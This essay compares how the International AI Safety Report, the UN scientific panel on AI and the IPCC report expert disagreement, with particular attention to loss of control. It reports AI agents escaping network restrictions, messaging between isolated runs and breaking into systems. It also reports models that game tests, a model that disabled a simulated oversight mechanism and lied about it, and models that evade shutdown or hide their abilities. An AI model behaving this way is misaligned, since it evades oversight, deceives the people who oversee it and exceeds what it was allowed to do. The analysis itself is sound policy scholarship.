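# Reporting expert disagreement instead of consensus in international AI risk reports

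## What international AI risk reports are and who writes them

The scientists who write international reports on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) have to decide what to tell government ministers when they disagree about a grave risk. They disagree most sharply about how fast AI will advance and whether people could lose control of it. They can describe the different positions and leave ministers to weigh them, or they can revise a sentence until everyone accepts it and print that. Two groups now face this choice regularly: the team behind the International AI Safety Report, which the UK government commissioned in 2023, and a scientific panel that the United Nations (UN) set up in 2025. People usually compare both with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which has reported to governments on climate science since 1990.

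All three produce assessment reports, in which appointed experts review existing research for governments without doing new research or recommending policy. For example, the experts might read a laboratory's paper on whether an AI system will resist a shutdown command, alongside many other papers, and judge how strong its evidence is. They would not run the test themselves or advise a minister on whether to license such systems.

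That restraint can frustrate people. When the UN panel launched its first report in July 2026, a reporter from Al Jazeera asked why it had not recommended an international body to examine AI models before release. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, replied that recommendations would politicise the work and damage the panel's ability to supply evidence, according to the United Nations transcript of the briefing. In practice, the reports are not fully separate from policy advice or new research. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, had opened the same briefing by telling governments not to wait, so they received advice alongside the evidence even though the panel gave none. The second International AI Safety Report, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), includes forecasts that the team developed with the Forecasting Research Institute, and developing forecasts is closer to new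 research than to review.

### The International AI Safety Report

This series began at the AI Safety Summit that the UK hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The attending countries agreed to support a report on the state of the science, and the UK commissioned Bengio to produce it, according to the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023). Bengio is a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal who won the Turing Award, the highest prize in his field.

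An interim report went to the next summit, in Seoul, in May 2024. *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) reports over 70 contributors. The first full report came out in January 2025, shortly before a summit in Paris, and by then the official count had reached 100. Late in 2025 the team published shorter "key updates", the first on new capabilities and what they imply for risk. The second full report followed in February 2026, ahead of a summit in India.

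In the second edition, Bengio and his colleagues dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, and kept to what they call emerging risks, meaning those that arise from the most capable systems. They narrowed it partly to avoid duplicating the UN panel. The narrower scope also moved the report towards the risks with the least evidence, where one would expect experts to disagree most.

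Bengio chairs the report, and Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl led the writing of the 2026 edition with a team of more than 30. Outside specialists read the early drafts. A consolidated draft then goes for review to an Expert Advisory Panel nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations, a group of senior researchers, and representatives of civil society and industry. Eighteen companies reviewed the 2026 edition, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, whose products the report assesses. The senior researchers include Geoffrey Hinton, who has warned that AI could wipe out humanity, and Arvind Narayanan, who argues that AI is a normal technology and that such fears are exaggerated.

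Reviewers comment on the draft, and the writers decide how to respond. The UK government rules for the first report gave the Chair final decision-making authority, and the 2026 writing team had full discretion over content. Governments can therefore nominate people to read the draft but cannot veto any of it. The United States declined to back the 2026 edition and is not on its list of nominating countries. The drawback of the writers' freedom is that nobody is bound by the result. According to a disclaimer, the text does not necessarily represent the views of the supporting governments, any individual writer, or the Chair.

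Britain probably bears much of the cost of the International AI Safety Report, although the 2026 edition does not list donors. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) commits Britain to continue providing the secretariat until the report finds a long-term international home. Mila's *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025), a notice from the Montréal research institute that Bengio founded, credits the UK's science department with supporting the work. Of the 14 secretariat staff named in 2026, nine belong to the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and five to Mila.

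### The UN panel

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), better known as resolution 79/325, established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. It provides for 40 members who serve for three years in a personal capacity, with no more than two from any one country or employer. Each year they must produce one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report that synthesises existing research, and they may add shorter thematic briefs. Military uses of AI are outside their remit.

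An open call in autumn 2025 drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries, according to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the panel. The Secretary-General nominated 40 people, weighing expertise against a balance of regions, disciplines and sexes, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026. In March the members elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as co-chairs. UN staff support the panel, but the UN does not review or approve its findings.

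The panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. Ressa said at the launch that the writing took about a month and a half. The following week, the panel presented the report in Geneva at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the annual UN forum that its work is meant to inform. The panel's next annual report is due for the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page.

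The governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund are on record as the panel's donors. Members must also disclose financial, professional and personal interests. The panel has still faced controversy. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, reported close links between the panel and donors who had financed the AI companies it assesses.

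The two AI reports are less independent than their separate origins suggest, so agreement between them is somewhat weaker evidence than agreement between two unrelated reports. Bengio leads one and co-leads the other. Two more members of the UN panel, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, were senior advisers to the 2026 International AI Safety Report, and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) cites that report repeatedly, including on why AI is hard to govern.

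### The climate panel as a model

Two UN agencies founded the IPCC in 1988, and 195 governments now belong to it. In each round of assessment, several hundred scientists review the published research on climate change, and they completed six rounds between 1990 and 2023. Governments are more involved in the IPCC than in either AI body, and approve its Summary for Policymakers line by line. The summary uses a fixed vocabulary for degrees of confidence. Bengio called the IPCC an inspiration for his report, and the UK government named it as a source of good practice when announcing the report's guiding principles. But an IPCC round takes between five and eight years, and neither AI group has that long. Ressa remarked at the July launch that the panel's figures ran only to May and already felt old.

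### What the experts are assessing

The International AI Safety Report covers general-purpose AI, meaning AI systems that can do many kinds of task, such as writing text, producing images and operating a computer. The models behind ChatGPT and Claude are familiar examples. The term excludes a program that can only look for eye disease in retinal scans, but the report does count AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure of biological molecules, because researchers can adapt the model to a variety of problems. The UN panel also covers narrower systems, although general-purpose AI is its main topic.

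The February 2026 report defines loss of control as a scenario in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. In September, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI adopted a wider definition in its first thematic brief. According to the brief's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the term covers any case where people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. This definition does not require the failure to be permanent.

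The event behind the brief shows how much the choice of definition can matter. Between May and July 2026, AI agents (systems that plan and act towards a goal with little supervision) got around network restrictions during cybersecurity training and tests at OpenAI. They exchanged messages between runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate, and broke into parts of the company's own systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. No human directed the individual steps. This was arguably a temporary loss of control under the wider definition, but not under the narrower one, because people stopped it. Two experts could therefore agree on every fact and still give a minister opposite answers about whether loss of control has happened. The panel treats the incident as a warning of one way it could happen.

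The incident also makes a February judgement by Bengio and his colleagues look out of date. Using evidence published before December 2025, they wrote that current systems lacked the capabilities to pose such risks. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is more guarded in *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the page that introduces the September brief. It gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control, and adds that halting these agents does not show that people could halt more capable ones.

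Timelines are estimates of when AI will reach given levels of ability. Small differences in the assumed pace of progress change these estimates a lot. The UN panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete has doubled every four to seven months. Over two years, doubling every four months multiplies that length by 64, while doubling every seven months multiplies it by about 11. Past rates also may not hold. Bengio and colleagues think it plausible that progress up to 2030 will slow, continue at its current pace, or accelerate dramatically if AI systems begin to speed up AI research. Officials who expect slow progress can wait for better studies, but those who expect fast progress may have to act before such studies are available.

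The 2026 report calls this difficulty the evidence dilemma. Governments that act early risk locking in measures that are ineffective or harmful, while those that wait for firm evidence risk suffering the harm they were waiting to understand. Both risks need to be reported, and it is easy to leave one out. In the executive summary of the UN report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI mentions only that evidence may come too late. The danger of acting on weak evidence appears some thirty pages later, and only by implication, so a minister who reads only the summary sees an argument for acting quickly.

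The dilemma also makes it important how a report describes disagreement. When the evidence is settled, experts mostly agree and the wording hardly matters. When the evidence is thin, a minister may treat a report of divided experts as a reason to wait and an agreed warning as a reason to act, even if the same people with the same opinions wrote both.

### Two things called consensus

In these discussions, "consensus" can mean either expert consensus or agreed text. Expert consensus is agreement among specialists about a matter of fact, such as whether human activity is warming the climate. Agreed text is wording that a report's authors, or the governments behind it, have jointly accepted, whether or not the wider field agrees.

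Both senses occur within two pages of the UN report. The panel describes its mandate as documenting "international scientific consensus and disagreements", which refers to views across the field. Its disclaimer then presents the report as "a broad consensus among its members", which refers to agreement among the 40 members on a document, and adds that the panel does not expect any member to endorse every point. Ressa went further at the launch and called the contents the minimum that all 40 agree on. Readers easily confuse the two senses. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai credits the panel's experts with a high degree of "scientific consensus" on several core issues, although the evidence shows only that they agreed on a text.

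People can accept the same sentence for different reasons. A researcher who expects AI to overtake human ability by 2030 and one who expects a long plateau can both sign a statement that the pace of progress is uncertain. Diplomats routinely agree on a text despite such differences. The General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 by consensus, although its member states agree on very little about AI. The panel's 40 members are also not a representative sample of AI researchers, since they are chosen partly for geography and range of disciplines. Specialists may even largely agree on a finding that a report omits because a few panel members, or a few governments where governments have a say, will not accept it.

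## How the two AI reports word agreement and disagreement

The rules for the International AI Safety Report cover both kinds of consensus. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* set them out in February 2024, three months before the interim report. Under paragraph 8, which covers the field as a whole, reports should make clear what experts agree on, set out "where and why there is disagreement" among them, and describe the arguments objectively.

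The word "why" means that a list of positions is not enough. Suppose two researchers both doubt that people will lose control of AI. One expects AI systems to remain too weak, and the other expects companies to catch misbehaviour in time. A sudden jump in abilities should worry the researcher who was counting on weak systems, but not necessarily the one who trusts the companies' monitoring. A minister who knows only that both are doubtful cannot tell what the jump means. Paragraph 8 does not, however, call for a count of the experts who hold each position.

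Paragraphs 31 to 33 deal with a much smaller group, the Expert Advisory Panel. The Chair and the secretariat try to get the panel to agree on the content. If the panel still disagrees, the Chair decides. Panel members then see a near-final version, and any who still object may add a note in a footnote or an appendix.

Bengio's panel could therefore agree unanimously on a sentence reporting that the field is divided. It could also disagree over a sentence that most of the field accepts, in which case Bengio would settle the wording and the objectors could add their notes.

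The rules let only panel members add a dissent note, so they gave no such right to Arvind Narayanan, who has been a senior adviser to every edition. They also cover only the interim report and the first full one, with a review due before any more came out. Bengio and colleagues write that the panel gave "technical feedback only" on the 2026 edition, and they mention neither a search for agreement within the panel nor dissent notes when they describe how they produced it.

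### Three camps in the interim report

In the foreword to *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, Bengio (2024) wrote that the writers had tried to deal with disagreement "with intellectual honesty", because analysing the differences would help governments make informed policy and encourage research to reduce the uncertainty. For example, a funder who knows that two camps disagree about whether monitoring works can pay for a test of it.

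He did not treat disagreement as desirable in itself. In their conclusion, the writers appeal to the precautionary principle, roughly the idea that a possible serious harm can justify acting before there is proof, and derive from it an "urgent need to broker consensus". This is slightly at odds with the rule against policy recommendations, but it suggests that they meant to record disagreement for now and hoped to see less of it later.

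The May 2024 report set out two positions on the pace of progress. Some experts thought a slowdown "by far most likely", while others thought extremely rapid progress possible or likely. The report attributed much of this difference to disagreement over whether developers could fix problems such as unreliability by adding data and computing power to existing techniques, or would need new breakthroughs. Readers could then follow the debate by checking whether larger models became more reliable.

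The earlier report defined loss of control as a situation in which society can no longer meaningfully constrain AI systems, even after it becomes clear that they are causing harm. It reported a broad consensus that AI systems at the time lacked the abilities for this. Experts disagreed about future systems. Some found such scenarios implausible, some found them likely, and others thought them unlikely but considered the possible harm too severe to ignore. According to the report, the disagreement was hard to resolve because there was no agreed method for estimating the likelihood.

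The writers also gave the evidence along with its weaknesses. Some mathematical models suggest that many capable AI agents would resist interference, since being switched off would stop them from reaching their goals. But most of these models assume a goal picked at random, while developers have considerable influence over the goals of real systems. Losing control also need not be catastrophic. For example, computer viruses have long spread almost irreversibly without bringing down the internet. The writers mentioned that several hundred researchers had signed a statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority, but cautioned that scientists' opinions cannot replace research.

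The account of loss of control gives almost no sense of how many experts hold each view. It refers to "some experts", "others" and "a subset of researchers", which could mean half the field or a twentieth of it. The chapter on jobs gives a clearer indication, reporting that economists regard a dramatic, AI-driven fall in demand for labour as "relatively fringe".

### The Irish dissent

One of the 32 members of the advisory panel, Ciarán Seoighe of Science Foundation Ireland (then a state research funder), put a dissent on record. It consists of two notes on page 86 of the interim report, under the heading "Differing views".

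He objected that the report's overall tone was too negative. He accepted that it described the future of AI as open, but thought its language could suggest that humanity's outlook was bleak whatever anyone did. He warned that this might reduce the report's influence on policymakers. He also asked for future editions to cover the effects of generative AI on education, democratic processes and the flow of information, and called the neglect of human rights assessments a significant omission.

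Seoighe objected to the overall tone and the choice of what to cover, which presenting a range of views cannot settle. Neither of his notes is about how fast AI will advance or how likely people are to lose control of it. Those questions divide the field most sharply, but nobody formally dissented over them, probably because the text already described the opposing positions. His notes are easy to miss because they come after the conclusion and take up less than a page, and they give little of the reasoning behind his views.

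Later reports addressed only some of his complaints. The 2025 edition warned in its key findings that uncertainty about AI can "evoke fatalism" and stressed that people's choices will decide the outcome. This partly addresses his worry about tone, whether or not he prompted it. He also wanted a broader scope, but the series narrowed to emerging risks in 2026. Much of what he asked for, including education, democracy and human rights assessments, is in the UN panel's report instead. Neither of the later editions has a section for differing views.

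### Agreement about the present, disagreement about the future

The first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), followed the interim report's pattern more plainly. It reported broad consensus that the general-purpose AI of the time lacked the capabilities needed for loss of control, and wide disagreement about the years ahead. It said advances could be anything "from slow to extremely rapid". Some experts thought that dangers such as mass job losses, AI-enabled attacks and loss of control were decades away, while others thought that general-purpose AI could harm whole societies within the next few years.

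This division is useful to a minister because researchers can test what today's systems do, so agreement about the present has stronger evidence behind it than agreement about 2030 would. But each new model can make the agreed part out of date, and one did so before the report was published. Work on the report ended on 5 December 2024. By the time it came out in January, OpenAI had announced early results from a model called o3, which did far better than earlier models on some of the hardest tests of programming, mathematics and abstract reasoning.

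Bengio responded with a Chair's note at the front of the report. He wrote that o3 had made a breakthrough on a test that he and many other experts had, until recently, thought out of reach. He took this as evidence that progress might stay fast or accelerate, but noted that there was no public information yet about o3's real-world performance. Footnotes to the summary's passages on the pace of progress refer readers to his note. Readers therefore got the experts' differing views on pace, along with one expert's judgement that new evidence favoured the faster side. He does not say how an expert who expected a slowdown interpreted the results. If all 33 members of that edition's advisory panel had needed to accept the wording, they might not have produced a comment in time.

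The description of the middle camp on loss of control also changed slightly between the two editions, from experts who saw a low-likelihood risk in 2024 to experts who saw a "modest-likelihood" one in 2025. The 2025 summary covers loss of control "within the next several years", whereas the 2024 interim report set no period. One would expect the shorter period to lower the estimate, but "modest" suggests a higher likelihood than "low". The passage does not explain whether anyone had changed their mind or the writers had merely chosen a different word. Readers cannot work it out, because the report gives words such as "low" and "modest" no fixed meaning.

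The 2025 edition also records broad agreement among researchers on which open questions it would help to answer: how fast abilities will advance, what level of risk should trigger precautions, and how general-purpose models work internally. A government could use that agreement to decide what research to fund, and experts could share it without changing their forecasts.

### The move to scenarios in 2026

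In the earlier summaries, Bengio and his colleagues wrote that some experts expected slow progress and others rapid progress. In the 2026 summary, they call each path "plausible" without saying who expects it. The contributors also describe their own differences more mildly. In 2024 and 2025 they wrote that they continued to disagree on questions "minor and major", and in 2026 they wrote that they "differ on some points".

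Bengio explains in his foreword that the team used more specific scenarios and forecasts to help policymakers understand the range of possible outcomes. The scenarios come from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body made up mainly of rich countries. The OECD worked with the report's team to fit them into the chapter on AI's abilities by 2030.

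| Scenario | What AI could do in 2030 | What would lead there | Historical parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Quickly perform some tasks that take people hours, but unreliably and with a lot of human help | Larger training runs stop paying off, or investment drops sharply | The speed of passenger aircraft, which levelled off after 1960 |
| Progress slows | Work as a useful assistant that can operate a computer and correct some of its errors, but struggles to learn new skills | Existing methods bring smaller gains, and investors see lower returns | Antibiotic discovery, which slowed after the 1960s |
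| Progress continues | Work as an expert collaborator on many digital projects that would take a person a month | Computing power and data keep growing, and algorithms keep improving | Moore's law, the doubling of computing power on chips about every two years |
| Progress accelerates | Match or surpass people at cognitive work, though still mostly lag behind them at physical work | Major algorithmic breakthroughs, with AI contributing more and more to its own development | DNA sequencing between 2000 and 2020 |

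The scenarios are easier to plan with than the old wording. An official can ask whether a licensing scheme would still work if an AI system could do a month of someone's job with only high-level directions, which is easier to answer than whether "extremely rapid" progress would cause trouble. The causes in the table's third column also preserve some of the "why" requested in paragraph 8, since experts who expect a stall and experts who expect acceleration disagree largely about those causes.

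The drawback is that all four scenarios have the same standing. Bengio and colleagues give no probabilities, so a reader could reasonably suppose that each scenario has a one in four chance, though nobody has claimed that. In the body of the chapter, Bengio and colleagues do report that developments since January 2025 had "largely remained consistent" with the rapid trajectories in the previous edition. One fast year does not settle what will happen by 2030, but it is relevant to anyone weighing the stall scenario. The executive summary contains only the weaker statement that current trends are consistent with continued improvement.

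The forecasts come with probabilities, so events can show them to be wrong, whereas no result could contradict the claim that progress might be anything from slow to extremely rapid. Experts consulted by the Forecasting Research Institute gave even odds that AI would solve 75% of undergraduate-level problems from FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, by 2030. In July 2026, the UN panel reported a best score on FrontierMath of 88%.

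### What the 2026 summary leaves out

The change of style also affected how the summaries cover loss of control. In the 2024 and 2025 summaries, the writers reported a consensus that current systems lacked the abilities to cause it and a split over future systems. In the 2026 summary, they report neither. They state as their own judgement, as of February, that current systems lack these abilities, and add that these systems are improving in relevant areas such as autonomous operation. They also warn that models increasingly recognise tests and find loopholes in them, so developers could miss dangerous abilities.

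A few lines later, they write that economists disagree about jobs. Some expect new jobs to make up for those that AI destroys, while others argue that widespread automation could significantly reduce employment and wages. The entries on jobs and on loss of control are about the same length, so lack of space does not explain why only the first mentions disagreement. A minister who reads only the summary will have no reason to suspect that AI researchers also disagree about loss of control.

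In section 2.2.2, more than 60 pages later, Bengio and his colleagues write that expert opinion on the likelihood of loss of control "varies greatly". Some experts consider outcomes as extreme as human extinction plausible, while others doubt them, either because they think AI will never develop the necessary abilities or because they expect monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour in time.

The writers trace the disagreement to three questions: what future systems will be able to do, whether those systems will tend to use their abilities against people's intentions, and where people will deploy them. This explains the disagreement better than the interim report's summary, which attributed much of it to differing expectations about how society would respond. Researchers can study the three questions separately. For instance, an evaluator can test whether a model can copy itself to a new server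 without settling whether it would try.

The account became less informative in one respect, because the opening points of section 2.2.2 describe two groups of experts instead of three. One group finds loss of control implausible, and the other finds it likely enough to merit attention because the harm could be so severe. Experts who simply thought it likely were a separate group in 2024 and 2025, but are now included in the second group.

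The summary of the 2026 edition omits both the experts who dismiss the risk and those who fear extinction, so it is hard to say whether the omissions make it more alarming or less. The result is a moderate statement that many people on either side could accept. In that respect it reads rather like an agreed text, although it did not need anyone's agreement. It also falls short of the rule in paragraph 8 as the UK government wrote it in 2024, if that rule still applies.

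### The UN panel's wording

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its report five months later, with the same scientist as co-chair. The panel's mandate also covers disagreements, but its disclaimer claims a broad consensus and adds that members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement with the findings" (presumably meaning "unanimous"). No member has to endorse every point, so the claim applies to the report as a whole and not to any particular sentence. A reader cannot tell whether all 40 members supported a given finding or only 25 did, and the report has no section like the one in which Seoighe's notes appeared.

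The panel writes in the executive summary that reliable methods for retaining control over highly autonomous AI systems "are lacking". It adds that there is no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow their instructions, and that cases of agents violating them are accumulating. Later it writes that the risk of losing control "grows significantly" as systems gain more freedom to act, and that current oversight cannot adequately manage this risk. It lists keeping agents controllable among the unsolved problems.

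In its report, the panel does not define loss of control, give a probability or date for it, or mention that experts disagree about it. The panel comes closest to attributing a view to anyone in a passage on using AI to write code for new AI, which "some forecasters" expect to speed up progress. The panel considers that this would also make loss of control more likely.

The phrase "grows significantly" gives the direction of a risk but not its size. A risk that rises from one in a million to one in ten thousand has grown significantly, and so has one that rises from one in ten to one in three. Members who believed either estimate could accept the sentence.

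The panel words its timelines similarly, describing what to expect in the short, medium and long term without giving years. It expects larger models and early agents first, then networks of agents combined with robots, and eventually agents that improve themselves and an "exponential acceleration of the technology". It mentions shortages of energy and high-quality data as obstacles, but it describes only one path, with no equivalent of the OECD's first scenario, in which progress stalls.

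| | Bengio and colleagues, February 2026 | Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of loss of control | AI operates outside anyone's control, and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible | No definition |
| Systems at the time | Lack the abilities, on evidence from before December 2025 | Sometimes violate instructions already, and oversight is inadequate |
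| Likelihood | Expert opinion "varies greatly" | No estimate, but the risk "grows significantly" as systems gain agency |
| Timing | Uncertain, with four scenarios for AI progress by 2030 | No date for loss of control, and stages of AI progress without years |
| Disagreement among experts | Yes, in section 2.2.2, with reasons | No mention |

The two reports also treat laboratory evidence differently. In February, Bengio and his colleagues described tests in which researchers gave a model a goal and told it to succeed "at all costs". The model disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what it had done. They added that models that behave this way in the laboratory typically fail in basic ways or get caught. In its executive summary, the UN panel reports only that AI systems in laboratories have violated safety instructions to avoid a shutdown. The panel may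 have meant other experiments, and its statement may be accurate. Still, a minister would probably judge the danger differently after learning what the researchers had told the model to do.

The panel is somewhat inconsistent about its main finding. It describes methods for retaining control as "lacking" in the summary but as "underdeveloped" in the governance section, which is a weaker claim. The governance section's only source for this claim is a 2015 paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a small American non-profit. That paper is good evidence that the problem is old, but it cannot show what methods researchers had in 2026.

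Some of the contrast between the two reports comes from their dates. The UN panel's figures ran to May 2026, and AI agents had improved since the previous December. The incidents at OpenAI between May and July also confirmed the panel's statement that agents violate instructions. Newer evidence could explain why the panel was more worried about current systems, but it would explain the missing disagreement only if the experts had come to agree within five months, which the panel does not claim.

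A change of authors does not fully explain it either. Bengio's name was already on three editions that describe the split. Hoda Heidari, who helped write the 2024 and 2025 editions, and Balaraman Ravindran, who was on the advisory panel for both, are now members of the UN panel too. The format and the process are more likely causes. The panel produced a short report on a wide subject within about three months of its first meeting in March 2026, and it wanted a text that 40 people from different fields could broadly accept.

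The panel does report disagreement on other subjects. It notes that forecasts of AI's economic effect differ by a factor of ten, sets several of them side by side, and says that current research does not allow a clear conclusion about jobs. It also records that some experts blame AI for interference in recent elections and that others contest this. So both the UN report and the summary of the February report describe a split among economists but not the one over loss of control. This may be partly because economists publish estimates of growth and wages that a drafter can easily compare. Estimates of the chance of losing control are rougher, and people often mean different events by the term.

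The panel also lists seven areas in which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions, including productivity, jobs, biological weapons and the environment. The list omits loss of control, although the panel describes it as a set of examples. In February, Bengio and his colleagues had written that there was too little evidence to determine whether the abilities and tendencies of current systems would develop into a loss-of-control risk, and the UN report does not supply the missing evidence. A reader who takes the list as a guide to what science does not know will get the wrong impression.

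The panel's wording has advantages. Most of its statements about control concern the present: reliable methods do not exist, agents sometimes break instructions, and evaluators cannot dependably detect a model that hides its abilities. People who expect catastrophe and people who think it very unlikely can accept all of these. Members from the United States, China and Russia signed the report, so it is harder for a government to dismiss as the opinion of one camp or one country. The wording also gives officials something definite to work on. The panel's web page reduces the report to one "central warning", that safeguards cannot keep up with AI's growing abilities, and a minister will remember that more easily than an account of three camps.

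But the same minister would not learn from the text how much to spend on the problem, or how soon. The text would read the same whether all the panel's members put the chance of a severe loss of control this century below 1% or half of them put it above 50%. It also omits the sceptics' main argument, that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour early enough to keep it under control. A government might reject that argument, but it should know that serious researchers make it, because the argument directly affects the choice between paying for better monitoring and restricting the systems themselves.

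## The case for agreed findings

An agreed text can be far more precise than the UN panel's. In August 2021 the IPCC's member governments approved a summary that gave a best estimate of how strongly carbon dioxide heats the planet and the probability that the true figure falls within a given range. Saudi Arabia, a major oil exporter, approved it, and so did island states threatened by rising seas. The argument for agreed findings on AI is largely that experts and governments could do the same, so it depends on how the IPCC reaches such precise agreement.

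The estimate concerns equilibrium climate sensitivity, the eventual rise in the Earth's surface temperature if carbon dioxide in the air doubles from its pre-industrial level. Officials need it to judge how much warming a given amount of emissions will cause. The estimate is a good example because its draft and approved wording are both public.

### From nominations to drafts

Governments and observer organisations nominate experts to write each IPCC report, and a bureau of climate experts elected by the governments chooses from the nominees. Under the IPCC (2013) rules of procedure, the authors should reflect the range of scientific views as well as different regions and levels of experience. The 2021 report on the physical science had 234 authors from 66 countries, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International.

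Experts review the first draft of an IPCC report. The second draft goes to both experts and governments, with an early version of the Summary for Policymakers, and governments later comment on the summary again in writing. The authors must answer every comment on the first two drafts, and the IPCC publishes the comments and answers with the finished report. The 2021 report received 78,007 comments over the three rounds, according to an IPCC fact sheet (2024). Each chapter also has review editors, who did not write it and check that its authors have considered the substantive comments.

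The rules require the chapters to identify competing views that have significant scientific support and to give the arguments. Governments then accept the chapters as a whole and review only the summary line by line. In 2021, the summary was about 40 pages for a 1,300-page report.

### Rating the evidence

Authors use calibrated language to keep their wording consistent. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out the version that the IPCC still used in 2021. Authors first rate the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, based on its type, amount, quality and consistency, and then rate the agreement as low, medium or high. They use these two ratings to judge their confidence in the finding on a five-step scale from very low to very high. No formula converts the ratings into a confidence level, but more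 evidence and more agreement should increase confidence. Authors also have to explain their judgement in the chapter so that readers can trace it back to the studies.

Confidence is not a probability. When authors can estimate a probability, from statistics, models or expert judgement, they use a second scale:

| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | At least 99% |
| Very likely | At least 90% |
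| Likely | At least 66% |
| About as likely as not | Between 33% and 66% |
| Unlikely | At most 33% |
| Very unlikely | At most 10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | At most 1% |

The terms overlap, so an outcome with a 95% probability is both likely and very likely. Authors may not write "about as likely as not" when they don't know how likely an outcome is. Instead, they report only the ratings for evidence and agreement. They can state an overwhelmingly supported finding as fact, without a qualifier.

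The approved summary in *Climate Change 2021*, by Allan, Arias and colleagues (2021), gives a best estimate of 3°C for climate sensitivity, with a likely range of 2.5°C to 4°C and a very likely range of 2°C to 5°C. The estimate draws on knowledge of how the climate works, temperature measurements, traces of ancient climates, and comparisons between models and observations. "Likely" means an assessed chance of at most one in three that the true value lies outside the range, and "very likely" means at most one in ten. The summary assigns high confidence to the lower limit of 2°C but only medium confidence to the upper limit of 5°C, so an official planning sea defences can see that the dangerous end of the range is the less certain one.

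The same terms can also be used to report how little is known. In the 2021 summary, Allan and colleagues found "only limited evidence, with medium agreement" that people have contributed to Antarctic ice loss. An AI panel could write "limited evidence, low agreement" about the likelihood of loss of control, if that was its assessment. Forty people who disagree about the risk could all accept that sentence, and a minister would learn from it that the experts are divided. The UN panel's report does not mention this division.

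### Line-by-line approval

About 300 delegates spent 11 meeting days on the 2021 summary, working online because of the pandemic. According to *Summary of the 54th Session of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (Bansard, Akanle Eni-ibukun and Davenport, 2021), delegates commented on a paragraph in a full session, and the panel's authors met separately to propose new wording. Smaller groups worked through the remaining objections before the full session approved the text.

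The numbers in the climate sensitivity finding did not change during approval. Arias, Allan and colleagues had given the same central figure and two ranges in the draft *Summary for Policymakers* that governments received in May 2021. The approved version added separate confidence levels for the upper and lower limits, and a sentence on why the quantity matters. The IPCC then replaced the wording in a figure in the report's first chapter with the approved sentence, because the chapters have to be consistent with the summary.

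Governments argued more about the opening headline. In the May draft, Arias and colleagues had called it "an established fact" that human influence has warmed the climate system, but those words had been removed by the time the session discussed the headline in July. Luxembourg, supported by France, the UK, Jamaica and others, wanted to say that human influence had unequivocally caused the observed warming. Saudi Arabia, China and India opposed this. The authors offered a compromise, and delegates replaced "climate system" with "atmosphere, ocean, and land", where the evidence was clearest. Saudi Arabia still objected to "unequivocally", and India thought the certainty differed between the three. Valérie Masson-Delmotte, who co-chaired the session, replied that the sentence was a statement of fact, and the authors agreed. Saudi Arabia eventually accepted it with a small edit.

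The resulting sentence, "It is unequivocal that human influence has warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land," was about as firm as the authors' draft. It was weaker than Luxembourg's proposal in one respect, because it doesn't specify how much of the warming people caused. A later paragraph gives a best estimate of 1.07°C of human-caused warming, compared with 1.06°C observed.

Authors attend IPCC approval sessions so that governments cannot change the science. According to Climate Service Center Germany's *IPCC AR6 made easy*, the authors decide whether a proposed amendment is scientifically correct. The written rules provide only for consulting the lead authors, so their power seems to rest partly on custom. They have less power over omissions. EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text of the Latest IPCC* relays a journalist's account that Saudi Arabia kept a line proposed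 by Finland, which blamed fossil fuels, out of a later summary.

### What agreement gives governments

The IPCC's defenders think these negotiations are worthwhile because governments afterwards share responsibility for the text. A minister whose delegation helped negotiate the wording cannot easily dismiss it later as the opinion of a few activists. The IPCC (2024) describes approval in a fact sheet as a dialogue between the scientists who write a report and the governments that will use it. De Pryck writes in *Governmental Approval* that the process makes member states active participants and gives them ownership of the content, although she goes on to question how it works in practice.

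Once governments have endorsed a summary, they are not supposed to reopen its contents in the UN climate negotiations, so diplomats can spend their time on who should cut emissions and by how much. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, calls this effect a "perceived binding force", a phrase he takes from earlier research. No government has a comparable commitment to the International AI Safety Report. The United States had never approved any of the report's findings, so it did not have to explain a change of mind about them when it declined to back the 2026 edition.

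Approving a report commits governments to its findings, but only to a limited extent. In October 2018 governments approved a special report on 1.5°C of warming. Two months later, at the climate conference in Katowice, Saudi Arabia, the United States, Russia and Kuwait refused to let the conference "welcome" it. They mostly fought over that verb and did not try to rewrite the findings, as one would expect if approval made a report harder to attack but did not make governments like it.

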